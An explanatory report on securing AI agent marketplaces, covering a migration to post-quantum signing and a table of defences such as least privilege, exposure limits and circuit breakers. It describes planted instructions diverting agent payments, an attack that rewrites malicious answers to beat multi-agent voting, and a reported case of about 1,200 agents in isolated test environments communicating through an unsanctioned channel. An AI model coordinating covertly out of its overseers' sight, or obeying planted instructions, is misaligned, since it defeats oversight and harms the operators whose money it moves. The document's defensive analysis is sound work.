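A weakness in a common signing method could be worse than a stolen issuer key. If attackers could work out private keys from public ones, they could sign as any agent or issuer that used the method, and replacing a key with another of the same kind would not help.

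On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

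The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and support its call for a faster move to the post-quantum standards. They had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the weak algorithms or say whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both. They also did not disclose how much computing an attack would need, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Their advice suggests, but does not confirm, that the weak algorithms are among those that the post-quantum standards replace, which include the usual signing methods. Nobody can tell from the statement whether an attacker could forge an agent's signature now or in a year. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research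 presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

New algorithms can have weaknesses of their own. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that others can easily check such an attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such flaws, because the internet is moving to new algorithms.

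### Replacing a signing method

Changing the signing method for a large population of agents takes more than giving each one a new key:

1. The marketplace lists everything that relies on signatures, including credentials, tokens, Agent Cards, payment mandates, attestation keys in chips and stored logs.
2. Hosts update their software to accept the new signatures. If agents switch before this, hosts will reject them.
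3. Issuers create new keys. Hosts obtain these through a channel that would still be safe if somebody could forge the old signatures.
4. Each agent generates a new key pair, and the issuer checks its operator again. A request signed only with the old key is not enough, for the same reason.
5. Agents sign with both methods for a time. Updated hosts require both signatures to be valid, so an attacker would have to break both methods.
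6. Hosts stop accepting the old method on its own.

The last step is difficult because some operators will upgrade late. If 990 of 1,000 have upgraded, the marketplace has to shut out the other ten customers or keep accepting old signatures. It should at least refuse old signatures in the names of the 990, since an attacker could otherwise pose as one of them with the old method.

Post-quantum signatures and keys can also make a delegation chain too large for a request header. Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve scheme, uses 64-byte signatures and 32-byte public keys. The smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, uses 2,420-byte signatures and 1,312-byte public keys. A chain with five signatures and five keys would grow from 480 bytes to 18,660. Many web servers by default reject a request header longer than about 8,000 bytes, so some protocols would have to send the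 chain in another part of the message.

Some agents would lose their identifiers if they had to replace their keys. In the Agent Trust Infrastructure design, an agent's identifier is a hash of its public key, so a new key creates a new identifier, which has no reputation unless something links it to the old one. AgentDID lets an operator replace a key and keep the identifier, but an attacker who could forge the administrative key's signature might take over the identifier before the operator replaces the key.

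Agents with short-lived credentials can switch to a new signing method as soon as their issuer and hosts are ready, but a key built into a chip may last as long as the chip. If the old method is broken, a forger could also produce a backdated order that looks as genuine as the real ones. The marketplace can guard against this by storing hashes of its existing records in a log signed with the new method while it still trusts the old one.

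### Who can apply which defence?

Reid and colleagues find that as agents move from one company's systems to shared platforms and the open internet, more of the useful controls are unavailable to the company that deployed them.

| Defence | Who can apply it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent's operator | What a diverted agent can do |
| Exposure limits | Hosts and payment networks | How much money is at risk at once |
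| Tracking where data came from | Each operator, and all of them together for data that crosses companies | The influence of untrusted text on important actions |
| Monitoring the whole population | A host, for activity on its own system | How long group failures go unnoticed |
| Circuit breakers | Hosts and payment networks | Losses while people investigate |
| Several independent issuers | Hosts, by requiring more than one credential | Damage from one compromised issuer |

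Least privilege means giving each agent only the powers its task requires. The manufacturer could use one agent to read web pages and another to pay. The reading agent would be allowed to send the paying agent only a product, a price and a dealer's name, and the paying agent would take the account number from the dealer's verified registration. A planted instruction could still influence which dealer the manufacturer chose, but it could not redirect the payment.

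Exposure limits contain losses even when nobody foresaw the cause. But separate limits for each owner don't cap the combined loss, and one instruction can affect every agent of the same make. If 200 firms use the same purchasing agent and each lets it send up to $5,000 to a new payee, an attacker could collect $1 million with the same instruction. A daily limit on what any new payee can receive from all buyers combined would reduce that loss.

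Software can also label text from outside and refuse to pay into an account whose number carries the label. Labeling is easy for a number that ordinary code copies between fields, but much harder for a recommendation, because anything a model writes after reading a page may reflect that page. A cautious system would soon label nearly everything as untrusted and ask people to approve it. When the agents belong to different companies, the purchasing agent's operator also has to trust the sourcing agent's operator to label its data honestly.

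Another defence is to give several agents the same task and compare their answers. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) presents an attack that repeatedly rewrites malicious answers and tests them on a simulated copy of the target system. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases against existing ways of combining answers. The paper's own rule, SecMAS, represents each answer's meaning numerically and chooses the answer most similar to a large enough subset of the others. SecMAS withstood all the attacks tested, including versions designed specifically to defeat it.

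SecMAS relies on most of the agents in each group being honest. A company that picks its own agents can often arrange that. In an open marketplace, an attacker who supplies three of five agents would control the majority. Honest copies that share an error would also agree with each other, which would make their answer look reliable. SecMAS's rule therefore complements checks on who owns the agents and what evidence they used, but can't replace them.

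Agents with separate credentials and machines may still act together. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated test environments communicated through an unsanctioned channel. METR and Redwood Research found this in an August investigation, which *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises. All the agents belonged to one company, so knowing their owner would not have revealed the problem.

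To catch failures like these, somebody has to monitor the agents as a group as well as individually. The marketplace could look for the same unusual phrase in many agents' messages, a sudden rush of orders to one payee, or prices that rise together without a rise in costs. None of these proves misconduct, since a popular product can also cause a rush of orders. The monitoring also gives the marketplace a detailed picture of its members' business, which is a serious drawback if it competes with them.

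A circuit breaker automatically pauses activity that crosses a threshold. If a planted instruction diverts $30,000 a minute to a new payee and staff need an hour to respond, $1.8 million would be lost. A rule that holds further payments to any new payee after the first $100,000 would act in less than four minutes. An attacker could stay below the threshold by spreading the money over many payees. A rival could also trigger the breaker on purpose, as it could a suspension, so the breaker should delay payments instead of cancelling them.

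A pause can also send thousands of purchasing agents to another marketplace at once, so hosts need to warn each other before pausing agents. Nobody can pause every agent on the open internet, and Reid and colleagues conclude that no existing actor is responsible for some of the remaining risks.
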